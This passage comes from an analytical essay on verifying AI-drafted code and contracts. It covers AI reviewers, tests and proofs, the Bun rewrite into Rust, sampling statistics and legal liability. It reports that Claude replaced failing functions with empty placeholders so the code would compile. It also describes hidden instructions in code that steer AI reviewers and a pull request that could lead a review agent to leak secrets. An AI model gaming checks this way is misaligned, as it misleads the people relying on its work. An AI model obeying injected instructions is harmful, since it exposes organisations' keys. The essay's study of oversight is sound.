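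To reduce false approvals, Monperrus proposes having several agents review each change, preferably built on different models, and requiring them all to agree. He would also add specialised security reviewers, because a model may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. But when every reviewer must agree, one false alarm is enough to block a change, so adding reviewers will hold up more sound code.

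### When the drafter and the reviewer are the same model

Shared blind spots seem most likely when the same model drafts and checks the work. If a model writes the invoice function on the assumption that 90 days run from the date of issue, it may well assume the same when it reviews the code. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to review its own work, and the silent defect still got through.

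Shen and colleagues found a related effect. Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the bug report alone, presumably because the fix was in its training data. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could reproduce completely, but 27% when it could reproduce the fix only in part. It may have compared the patch with the memorized fix instead of with the report, though the first group of bugs may also have been harder to review. A drafter with the same training could have memorized the same fix, so its patch could look familiar to the checker even if it was wrong.

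OpenAI uses the same underlying model to draft and review code, so its figures come closest to testing whether a model can check its own work. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, and after 53% of its comments on human-written ones. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code.

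Shared blind spots could explain both results, but there are other possible explanations. People may act more readily on comments about code they wrote themselves, and Codex may get different kinds of task. Trębacz and colleagues think the two rates are close enough to suggest that oversight isn't weakening much. Their set of known bugs can't settle the question because it came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so it would exclude any bug that every version of the model misses.

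In a fairer test, two models would each write a batch of drafts and review both batches. If each model missed 30% of the faults in its own drafts and 20% of those in the other's, neither a weaker reviewer nor a harder batch could explain the difference. A company could use the result to decide whether to buy its drafting and reviewing models from different suppliers.

An attacker can also cause several AI reviewers to miss the same flaw. Monperrus acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text within the code, and that no defence fully solves this. Reviewers built on different models may all follow the same hidden instruction. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious pull request could do worse by getting a review agent to give away an organisation's passwords and keys, which the agent can often access.

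### People and AI reviewers together

In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise AI-written code. People who worked with it found more bugs than people working unaided, and reported fewer imaginary ones than the model did by itself. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks than reviewing a real codebase and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

The best recent evidence on a human and an AI checking together comes from a study by Worledge and colleagues, in which law students caught more defects with an AI assistant than without one. The assistant made them much better at comparing sums of money but no better at checking the debtor's address.

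The person in such a team has to judge the AI reviewer's comments, which can be hard. Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own old code, then realizing only after an hour of investigating that the AI was right. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, and she said they found it very hard to judge code that they hadn't written and didn't have to maintain. Someone with 15 minutes to review a whole change will dismiss some correct warnings.

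She may also check less carefully when the AI reports no faults. In the earlier example, she misses 40% of faults and the AI reviewer misses 30%, independently, so 12 in 100 get through. If a clean AI report makes her skim and she misses 60% of the faults that reach her, 18 in 100 get through. That is still far fewer than the 40 she would miss alone, so the AI reviewer can still help even if it makes her somewhat complacent. The danger is greater if she skims where the AI is weakest. The AI may be excellent at finding a wrong symbol but very bad at noticing that nobody asked who should be allowed to download an invoice, and a clean report doesn't show which kinds of fault it is good at finding.

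In their study of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, Xu and colleagues measured speed, not accuracy. AI review did not reduce maintainers' workload. But after maintainers adopted it, people's pull requests became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer altered files. The researchers suggest that contributors may tailor their work to the AI reviewer. Smaller changes should be easier for people to check. AI review was also associated with faster merging, but less so for larger changes, which is consistent with the idea that these still need considerable human attention.

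### AI graders of legal text

For contracts, AI reviewers have done best when they had written rules to apply. In Whitehouse and colleagues' invoice study, AI models applied written billing rules much more accurately than lawyers did. A contract playbook gives an AI reviewer similar rules, and the reviewer can check every clause of every draft against them without getting tired. Without such rules, an AI reviewer can raise too many false alarms, as one older model did in Roy Choudhury and colleagues' test.

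In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tried to make an AI system grade legal work as lawyers do. The system graded answers to questions about contracts, which is easier than judging a whole draft. The researchers work for the legal software company Robin AI and for Amazon Web Services. They asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers break it into separate statements, check each one against the contract, decide whether it is relevant and look for important omissions.

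The AI grader follows the same steps. In one example, the question is "What are the payment terms?" The grader marks two statements in the answer as correct and one as irrelevant. It then adds a statement the answer left out, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. The answer scores two-thirds for relevance because two of its three statements were useful, and two-thirds for completeness because it included two of the three statements it needed. The combined score is also two-thirds.

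The statement marked irrelevant was that the order form may set different payment terms. A lawyer for the customer might disagree, because an order form that shortens the 45-day payment period could put her client in breach. Whether the statement is relevant depends on what the client plans to sign.

Enguehard and colleagues compared the combined scores with lawyers' grades. The correlation was 0.37 on Robin AI's own contracts and 0.35 on a public set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. On a five-step scale, the grader matched the lawyers' grade exactly for 50% of the answers in the first set and 35% in the second. Its correlation with the lawyers' grades was higher than that of the other methods they tried, but still far too weak to decide which individual contracts are safe to sign. Lawyers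 also disagree with one another about relevance, so no grader could score close to 1.

One rival method matched the lawyers' grades more often on the public set, at 45%, because it gave almost every answer a near-perfect score and many answers deserved one. A law firm could therefore choose a poor AI reviewer if it looked only at how often the reviewer agrees with lawyers. If 90 of every 100 drafts are sound, a reviewer that approves everything will agree with a lawyer who makes no mistakes 90% of the time, but it will miss all 10 flawed drafts.

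The researchers used one model to write the answers and another to grade them, so that the grader wouldn't favour its own answers. Both models were successive versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may still have shared many tendencies. They date from 2024, and a current model's grades would probably match the lawyers' more often.

### What nobody told the reviewer

Even a better model won't catch every error, because some of what a reviewer needs isn't in the draft or in any document it can open. Trębacz said that OpenAI's reviewer has to make "calculated guesses" because it doesn't have access to developers' specific intentions. She and her colleagues explain that a checker can have extra information about the task's requirements during training. In real use, it often has an incomplete specification and code that keeps changing.

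Suppose the buyer of the electric motors told her lawyer by phone that she might switch suppliers within a year, and that she had accepted a low limit on liability in return for a better price. The lawyer's instructions to the AI drafter mention neither point. An AI reviewer reads the draft and the instructions, and warns that the limit has no exception for leaked designs. That is a sensible warning, but the client may already have made up her mind about it. The reviewer then passes the 24-month minimum term, which is ordinary, clearly worded and the one thing in the contract that would ruin her plans. (It may well flag the conflict with clause 14.1, but it could just as easily recommend deleting the right to leave early.)

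More AI reviewers with the same instructions would have the same gap, even if each came from a different company. The lawyer can close part of it by writing down what the client said and giving the note to the reviewer. She can also have the reviewer list the assumptions its approval depends on, such as "the buyer intends to stay for two years", which she would immediately recognize as false. This works only if she has spoken to the client, and the list will omit any assumption the model fails to identify.

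## Which checks work without a human reading the whole draft?

Programmers can run code against tests, and software can confirm that a contract contains the clauses a company requires, without anyone reading the whole draft. This helps when a lawyer has the client's wishes in writing but lacks the time to read every contract against them. These checks find only what someone thought to look for, but they work equally well however many drafts there are.

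### Tests, types and comparisons

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. Passing shows only that the program handles that input. The bill splitter passes with £30 between three people and fails with £10 between three. A programmer can check more inputs with the same effort by testing a rule instead of an example. She can have the computer try 10,000 random bills and add up the shares each time, which will reveal the missing penny almost at once. She no longer has to think of a total that doesn't divide evenly, but she still has to remember that the shares must add up to the bill.

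A type checker examines a program without running it and confirms that each part receives the kind of data it is designed to take, such as a whole number instead of a word. It covers every line, including those that no test reaches, but it doesn't check whether the values are right. The faulty bill splitter passes because it returns a list of whole numbers, as it should.

If an older program already does the job, programmers can run it and the AI-drafted program on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand, so they can compare millions of cases. If the outputs match, the new program behaves like the old one on those inputs. The comparison can't expose a fault that both programs share or test a feature the old one never had.

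### What a proof adds

A formal proof covers every possible input at once. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the bill splitter it could be that, for any total and any number of people above zero, the shares add up to the total and no two differ by more than a penny. Here is a version that meets it:

```
def split_bill(total, people):
    share, left_over = divmod(total, people)
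    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (people - left_over)
```

The second line divides the total and keeps the remainder, so that total = people × share + left_over. The third line gives one extra penny to as many people as there are pennies left over. The shares therefore add up to

$$\text{left\_over} \times (\text{share} + 1) + (\text{people} - \text{left\_over}) \times \text{share} = \text{people} \times \text{share} + \text{left\_over} = \text{total}.$$

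A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so an AI system can supply both the code and the proof, and nobody has to read either.

Somebody still has to read the specification, which may be much shorter than the code. The proof shows only that the code meets the written requirements, so it can't reveal that a requirement is missing. If the specification for the invoice function requires only that customers can download invoices for up to 90 days, the checker will accept a function that lets every customer download everyone else's invoices too.

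### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in a good result, but he describes the failures in unusual detail.

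The old program had 535,496 lines. About 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at a time, some writing and others reviewing, and after eleven days Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan planned for private study, one person would need about 8,000 hours, or four working years, to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, but he had to rely mostly on other evidence for his confidence in the translation.

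The first check was the Rust compiler, which checks the code's types as it translates the code into a runnable program. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors. When Claude was told to get the code to compile, it began replacing the functions that failed with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this. When the code finally compiled, the program crashed as soon as it started.

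The tests established much more, namely that the old and new programs behaved the same way in a very large number of cases. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both programs. On one system, the suite contained 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, after making sure that they were really running and that Claude hadn't skipped any. At that point he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it.

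He was right to wait, because the translation had introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner says the team has fixed them all, and he explains four:

- One line both updated a list and checked the result. In Rust's release version the compiler removes such checks, and here it removed the update too. The development version worked.
- Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte.
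- A placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.
- A stray letter appeared after package names in one of the menus.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so a person comparing the two versions could easily have missed them too. The lower file-name limit also exposed a mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code, where the higher limit had kept it from having any effect.

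Rust's compiler provides a guarantee similar to a narrow proof. In ordinary Rust code, it rejects a program unless it can verify that no part uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice. Faults of this kind caused a large share of Bun's earlier crashes. About 4% of the new code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not make this check, and a mistake there can still cause faults elsewhere in the program. The compiler has therefore checked several hundred thousand lines of AI-written code, but only for how they handle memory, and it had accepted the code behind all 19 regressions.

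According to Sumner, the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. Subtracting the 19 regressions from the 128 fixes doesn't measure the improvement, because the bugs range from crashes to miscoloured help text, and the 19 are only the regressions that somebody noticed. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, though nobody knows how many regressions they would have introduced.

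### Releasing to a few users first

After the merge, the team set up fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on many variations of strange input and checks for crashes. It ran Bun's file-reading code 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Fuzzing is very good at finding inputs that nobody would think of, but it needs a visible sign of failure, such as a crash, so it can miss a function that returns a plausible wrong answer.

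The next step was a staged release, in which a small group of users gets the new version first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. Bun offered the Rust version as a preview that people could choose to install, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. The developer Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained a version of Bun newer than the latest public release. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

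A trial in which no one reports trouble is stronger evidence when it has more users. If a fault crashes the program for one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of exposing it. If the fault affects one user in 100,000, the same trial has only a 3% chance. When users report trouble, the team can roll back to the old version, often within minutes.

Silent defects pass this check too. A trial of the invoice function with 3,000 honest customers would not reveal the defect, because none of them would try another customer's number. A company can try new contract wording on a few small deals before using it on large ones, but the trial might have to last for years, and the company can't undo the agreements it has signed.

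### Templates, playbooks and term checkers

The contract check closest to a proof is an exact comparison with a template that a lawyer has already approved. The template has blanks for details such as names, dates and prices. Software compares everything outside the blanks character by character, and the lawyer reads only the differences. She can review a 30-page agreement with twelve altered lines in minutes.

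Comparing a draft with an approved template works only if the AI system fills in the blanks and leaves the rest alone. If it rewrites clauses to make them read better, the comparison flags every one of them. The check also depends on whose template the parties use, since a supplier that has to sign a large customer's form gets no benefit from its own template. Any fault in the approved template will also appear in every contract made from it, and the comparison won't flag it.

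A playbook comparison is less exact. For each rule, software looks for a clause on the subject and checks whether it meets the company's position, such as that a liability cap must be at least twice the yearly fees and must not apply to data leaks. Comparing two numbers is mechanical, but recognising that a badly worded sentence is a liability cap takes interpretation. Companies increasingly use AI reviewers for that part, and these reviewers also make mistakes.

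Checkers for defined terms and cross-references are simpler. The software checks that the contract defines each capitalised term exactly once and that every cross-referenced clause exists. Like a type check on code, this covers the whole document and shows that its parts are consistent, but not that they make sense.

The table applies these checks to the payroll contract, the motor supply agreement and the mistyped penalty from the LegalBenchmarks.ai study. Its entries are based on how each check works, not on a trial.

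| Fault | Approved template | Playbook comparison | Term and reference checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability clause refers to clause 9 instead of clause 10 | Prevents it, unless somebody renumbers the clauses | Misses it | Misses it unless it compares the clauses' subjects |
| No exception for leaked data | Prevents it if the template has the exception | Finds it if the playbook requires one | Misses it |
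| "Delivery" means two different things | Prevents it if a lawyer has approved both clauses together | Misses it | Misses it, because the term has a definition |
| 30-day right to leave conflicts with a 24-month minimum | Shows the new schedule as a difference | Finds it only if a rule covers minimum terms | Misses it |
| Penalty of 9% instead of 10% | Misses it, because the figure fills a blank | Misses it if the company accepts both | Misses it |
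| Buyer expects to switch suppliers within a year | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A basic reference checker misses even the simplest fault, the wrong clause number, because clause 9 exists. To catch the mistyped penalty, another automatic check has to compare the figures in the contract with those in the agreed deal terms. Together, the automatic checks should catch most faults in standard wording. A person still has to judge whether two clauses written for this deal work together, whether the deal carries a risk that the playbook doesn't cover, and whether the client can accept the terms.

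### What a clean sample shows

A firm that uses these checks will want to know how many faults still get through, and it can find out without reading everything. It picks contracts at random and has a lawyer read those thoroughly. If a share *p* of all the contracts is faulty, and she recognises a share *d* of the faulty ones she reads, the chance that she finds nothing wrong in *n* contracts is

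$$(1 - d \times p)^n.$$

If a lawyer who catches every fault (*d* = 1) finds none in 300 contracts, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding no faults would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. If she catches only half the faults, the upper limit rises to about 2%, so 200 out of 10,000 contracts could still be faulty.

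| Contracts read, no faults found | Highest likely fault rate if she sees every fault | If she sees half of them | Possible faulty contracts in 10,000 if she sees half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 5,200 |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 590 |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 60 |

The first row matters because small trials are common. Williams describes lawyers who test a tool on a few documents, judge the results acceptable and rely on it from then on. But a tool that gets one in four contracts wrong can still produce ten good ones in a row.

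The lawyer's detection rate matters as much as the sample size, and it differs between kinds of fault. If she notices only 15% of omissions and finds none in a sample of 300 contracts, there could still be omissions in nearly 7% of all the contracts, or about 670 in 10,000. The firm can measure her detection rate by planting faults in some of the contracts she reads. It can also give her much more time per contract than an ordinary reviewer gets, because she reads only 300.

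Finding a fault is also useful, because the firm then knows what to look for. One fault in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, assuming she catches every fault in the sample. But if that fault is a liability clause with the wrong reference, software can search the other 9,700 contracts for the same mistake.

### One contract out of ten thousand

Williams objects to this approach because he thinks statistical methods don't apply to generated documents. Lawyers already use statistics to check software that sorts documents for a lawsuit, because the documents form a fixed set and someone can estimate how many of the relevant ones the software found. He argues that a generated document is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from anything, so a judgement about one output doesn't carry over to another.

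This goes too far as a general claim. Once a firm has produced 10,000 contracts, they are a fixed set too, and a random sample estimates the faulty share as it would for any other set. The firm can use that estimate to decide whether to keep using the system and how much to spend on checking. The estimate no longer applies once the system changes, though, and Williams notes that a model's performance can shift even when its name stays the same.

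The objection is much stronger for a client signing a single contract. A company buying payroll services learns that about 2% of contracts from this system may be faulty, but nobody has read its own contract, which may be the only one in the batch that puts 4,000 people's bank details at risk. The firm can average its losses over 10,000 contracts, but the client could lose £2 million on this one.

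The firm's figures can also hide faults in unusual contracts. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 contracts are unusual, half of those are faulty, and all the ordinary ones are sound. A random sample of 300 will include about three unusual contracts, and there is a 22% chance that it will contain no faulty ones. The firm would then report a very low fault rate even though half of its unusual contracts were faulty.

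### From checking everything to sampling: Garfield AI

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letter up to trial. It drafts court documents rather than contracts, but its founders had to decide how much of the output a lawyer should read. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in spring 2025 after asking how it would check the quality of its work. The system can't propose case law, where invented sources are a particular risk, and it takes no step without the client's approval.

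In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, Philip Young, the solicitor who founded the firm with the physicist Daniel Long, said he would check everything before it went out at first, then move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach". The American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, a podcast recorded after the launch, also introduces him as reviewing all the output. In it, Young says the firm reports to the regulator every quarter.

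The move to sampling doesn't seem to have happened by April 2026. In *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), Young says that a lawyer still checks documents created by a language model before the firm issues them, and that users also review and approve every document. A rule-based system controls the overall process and determines when the language model is used. It is unclear from Young's account whether a lawyer also checks what the rule-based part produces by itself.

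But Young no longer seems to think the checking does much good. He told Thomas that a lawyer rarely has to adjust anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". A lawyer can make a correct document worse by changing it, but Young gives no figures, and a reviewer who rarely changes anything may be reading very good drafts or missing their faults. Young could find out which by planting faults in some drafts and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

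The firm has since won its first trial. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that, after a three-hour hearing on 14 May 2026, a London court awarded a freelancer the £7,000 she was owed and dismissed the counterclaim. She had paid Garfield about £400. The barrister who argued the case called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient" for the trial. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) says that no lawyer handled the work before the trial, which is hard to reconcile with Young's account unless checking doesn't count as handling.

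Legal Cheek reports that the firm has handled more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000. Checking that many claims could give a useful estimate of the fault rate. If a careful lawyer had checked 600 and found no faults, the rate would probably be below 0.5%. But "rarely" implies that the firm's lawyers made some corrections, and the firm hasn't published how often they did or how serious the mistakes were. The win shows that the documents in one disputed case were good enough, but it is little evidence about the other claims.

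### Deciding which drafts to read

Young planned to sample by risk, so that a lawyer would read more of the drafts where a fault is likely or would do the most harm. For code, a team might select changes to payments, permissions or the deletion of data. Signs of a risky contract could include a high value, personal data, unlimited liability or many departures from the template.

Sorting drafts by risk can help a reviewer catch many more faulty ones when time is short. For example, a reviewer might have time to read 100 of 1,000 drafts and catch 60% of the faulty ones she reads. Suppose 100 of the drafts are high-risk, 20 of them faulty, and the other 900 are low-risk, nine of them faulty. If she picks her 100 at random, she catches about two faulty drafts. If she reads the high-risk group, she catches 12. If the sorting rule recognises only half of the high-risk drafts and she spends the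 rest of her time on low-risk ones, she catches about six.

LawFairy, an immigration firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, has built this kind of sorting into its service. Its software applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria, and flags matters such as a person's credibility for human input. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, warns that such a system may miss cases whose facts trigger an exception that its rules don't contain. Those cases are then treated as routine, and nobody checks them. A firm can guard against this by reading all the high-risk drafts and a random sample of the others, since faults in the sample show where the sorting goes wrong.

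Authors can also save reviewers time by supplying evidence with the draft. The programmer responsible for the invoice function would list each requirement next to the test that covers it, including a test in which a customer requests someone else's bill. For the payroll contract, the lawyer who instructed the AI system would list the agreed terms, the clause that implements each one, every departure from the template and the risks she had considered. The reviewer then checks the list and reads the clauses it cites. A missing risk, such as data leaks, is easier to notice in a one-page list than in a 30-page contract. But if the author has the AI system write the list too, the list may omit the same risks as the draft.

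Newman and colleagues recommend requiring developers to work through an AI review of their own code before they submit it. Developers in their survey rated such measures highly, but the researchers didn't count faults, so the study can't show whether fewer got through.

### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI laboratories, in which people explain their work without AI. The auditor studies a component or an experiment in advance, then spends up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, who get too little notice to cram. They may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to produce answers, and they must say if they learned something only after approving the work.

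Teams need to understand the design thoroughly, along with how the code behaves and how they made their decisions. They need only know the results well, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since experts in general can't. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure holds up the work and every release that depends on it. Repeated failures can force the withdrawal of versions already in use. Individuals face no penalty, and teams can appeal.

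Auditors would examine only a sample, and Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. This approach requires less evidence than the contract sample, because one failure is enough to prompt a closer look and the auditors don't need to show that failures are rare.

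An audit could also work on people who review contracts, although Bodkin and colleagues designed it for AI research and regard wider use as a question for later. A partner might ask the lawyer who approved the payroll contract what the client could recover if the supplier lost the employees' bank details. If she had never thought about it, the question would make her realise that. But understanding the contract doesn't guarantee that it is correct, because she might explain every clause perfectly and still have forgotten a risk that the partner also forgets to ask about.

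The prospect of an audit might also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The audits themselves are untested. The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if nearly every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

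## Who answers for a fault that the reviewer missed?

If the payroll supplier loses the employees' bank details, the company loses £2 million and can recover only £60,000 under the contract. The AI system that drafted clause 12 can't pay the difference, because it isn't a legal person. That leaves the lawyer who approved the draft and the business that sold the AI system. The company's chances of recovering the money from either depend mostly on rules that are older than AI.

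### What the rules ask of lawyers

American guidance starts from Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024. As Williams explains, it tells lawyers to keep a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, and to verify its output. How much they verify should depend on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". They may also draw on other people's expertise. The opinion applies to contracts as well as court work.

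Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), in force since 1 June 2026, lawyers and litigants may use AI to prepare court papers and shouldn't have to disclose it. Each court can choose to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who used AI to review the paper carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, the signer certifies that both requirements were met, and the court can punish the signer if it finds that they weren't.

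The New York policy covers only documents prepared for a court, so it doesn't apply to the payroll contract, even if one side later produces it as evidence. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report for England and Wales, has the same limit.

A better English source for contracts is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, barristers and academics, published in July 2026. The taskforce's statements aren't binding, though English judges have adopted earlier ones. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the taskforce's view that a court is likely to find a professional negligent if she doesn't oversee an AI system's output. She should also make sure that somebody has tested the system enough to show that it suits the task. But avoiding AI can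 be negligent too, for instance if a lawyer never suggests it to a client with a huge number of documents to review.

A lawyer who breaches her duty to the court faces different consequences from one who breaches her duty to a client. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and Professional Negligence* describes two English cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which the court referred the people involved to their professional regulators. A judge can make such a referral over an invented citation even if nobody lost money. A client with a defective contract has to bring a claim herself and prove a loss, usually years later, and no judge will have read the contract before then.

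### Rules that call for evidence nobody has

Williams analysed ten sets of rules, reports and training materials that bind or guide New York's lawyers and courts. He concludes that together they require what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A lawyer understands a tool's limits only if her confidence in it matches its performance. To verify in proportion to the task, she needs to know which tasks the tool does badly, and when she reviews a draft she has to decide what to accept and what to override.

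Suppose she has an hour for the payroll draft. If the tool gets one cross-reference in 200 wrong but leaves out a necessary exception in one contract in ten, she should spend most of the hour thinking about what is missing. If the rates are reversed, she should check the clauses that the draft refers to. These numbers are invented because she has no real ones, which is Williams's point. She would also need to know how serious each kind of fault is and how likely she is to notice it.

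Williams cites one study in which general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58–82% of questions about case law, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. But those studies tested particular tools on research questions at one point in time, and didn't measure how serious the errors were or how easy they were to detect.

The New York documents call for more than this. One training course tells lawyers to find out whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. The state bar association tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability, though it acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

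Williams argues that institutions fill the gap with procedure. They write policies, run small pilots, require human review, appoint specialists and send people on courses. But a specialist can't supply error rates that nobody has measured. The New York court system approves AI tools for its staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular legal task. Legal aid organisations, which have little money or technical help, are advised to track their own error rates. One suggested measure is the share of outputs that a reviewer accepts at first sight, but a lenient reviewer can raise that share.

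Review and certification can then become a formality. According to Williams, a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it but doesn't claim that she was right to rely on the tool. This slightly understates the New York model rule, because her signature also certifies that the filing contains nothing fabricated, which she can check. But it doesn't certify that the AI system included every relevant precedent.

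Williams's counterexample is software that sorts documents for a lawsuit. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade because computer scientists and lawyers worked together to measure its reliability. He wants a similar effort for AI drafting, with shared lists of legal tasks, common measures of error, regularly updated benchmarks, and testing software that firms can run on their own confidential documents.

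Williams works for the New York courts, and nearly all the documents he studied come from that state. Some of them cover only court work, but his diagnosis probably fits contracts even better, because researchers have measured less there. He is too hard on local testing, though. He objects that every organisation tests differently and keeps the results to itself, so the results never form a shared body of knowledge. That matters to the profession, but a firm that deliberately leaves exceptions out of its own drafts still learns how many of those omissions its lawyers catch.

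### The case for a named person

A defender of the rules could point out that nobody publishes error rates for junior lawyers either. Partners have always signed off juniors' work without such figures, and the rules hold the partner responsible. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* cites the English conduct rule that solicitors remain accountable for work others carry out on their behalf. The Law Gazette applies the same principle to AI, saying that a solicitor who adopts an AI-generated analysis is responsible for the advice.

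This arrangement has advantages even when the error rate is unknown. The client knows whom to ask and whom to sue. English solicitors must carry insurance against such claims, so there is usually money to pay a successful claim. The person who signs has a reason to refuse an unsuitable tool or insist on more time. Some checks also don't depend on the error rate. For example, a lawyer can look up every case cited in a brief, however rarely the tool invents one.

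The comparison with juniors is weaker than it looks. A partner who has worked with a junior for a year knows where she tends to make mistakes and can ask her why she wrote a clause. An AI system's performance can change while its name stays the same, and its explanations may be wrong. Making a named person responsible for faults makes the client more likely to get compensation, but only after the harm has occurred.

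### After a faulty contract is signed

A company that signs a contract normally has to honour it, whether or not anyone there read it. This applies even if an AI system drafted the contract. English courts do correct some mistakes, and the faults in the earlier examples show the limits of what they will correct.

The payroll contract's reference to clause 9 instead of clause 10 is the easiest fault to correct. A court can read the reference as "clause 10", because both the mistake and what the parties meant are obvious.

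If the contract states a penalty of 9% but the parties had agreed 10%, the mistake is harder to correct because nothing in the text looks wrong. A court can order a correction, called rectification, if emails prove that both sides intended the contract to say 10%. If only one side made the mistake, that side generally has to show that the other knew about it and kept quiet.

The court would interpret "Delivery" in the motor contract as a reasonable reader who knew the background would. The buyer can't be sure in advance which meaning the court would choose.

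An English court probably won't add the missing data-leak exception to the contract. Courts add a term only if the contract wouldn't work sensibly without it or if the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. A limit on liability works without the exception, and the supplier can argue that it priced the deal on that basis. So the courts offer least help with omissions, which reviewers also find hard to notice.

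### Claiming against the lawyer

The company may still have a claim against the lawyer who approved the draft, but it has to show that she fell below the standard of a competent lawyer. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists failure to validate AI output among the allegations a professional might face.

Detection rates could matter in court, because missing a fault may not be negligent if most competent lawyers would have missed it too. The client would then bear the loss although nobody was careless. A court would probably expect a lawyer to think of data leaks in a payroll contract. It might be more forgiving if the lawyer missed the two meanings of "Delivery".

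The company also has to show that the mistake cost it something, which is difficult because the supplier might have refused the exception. The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), where solicitors had failed to warn a buyer that its contract lacked an important protection. The buyer had to prove that it would have tried to renegotiate, and that there was a real chance the seller would have agreed. Damages then reflect that chance. If the payroll supplier had a 40% chance of accepting the exception, the company's claim is worth about

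$$0.40 \times (£2{,}000{,}000 - £60{,}000) = £776{,}000.$$

The lawyer's terms may cap her liability at less than that. In England the company usually has six years to sue, with some extra time for negligence claims if the damage was hidden, but the clause can go untested for longer.

The client's own conduct also matters. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that, under the final Legal Statement, courts can reduce damages when the injured party was partly at fault, as when someone follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing it is dangerous. A client who wrongly told her lawyer that the supplier would hold no personal data might likewise lose part of her claim.

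### When the faulty draft is code

If the invoice function shows customers each other's bills, they will complain to the company that runs the service. Much of the dispute will concern data protection law, which the Legal Statement doesn't cover. On the other legal questions, Whittaker, who belonged to the statement's expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can be liable for an employee's careless use of AI. But nobody can be liable in this way for the conduct of the AI system itself, because it isn't a legal person.

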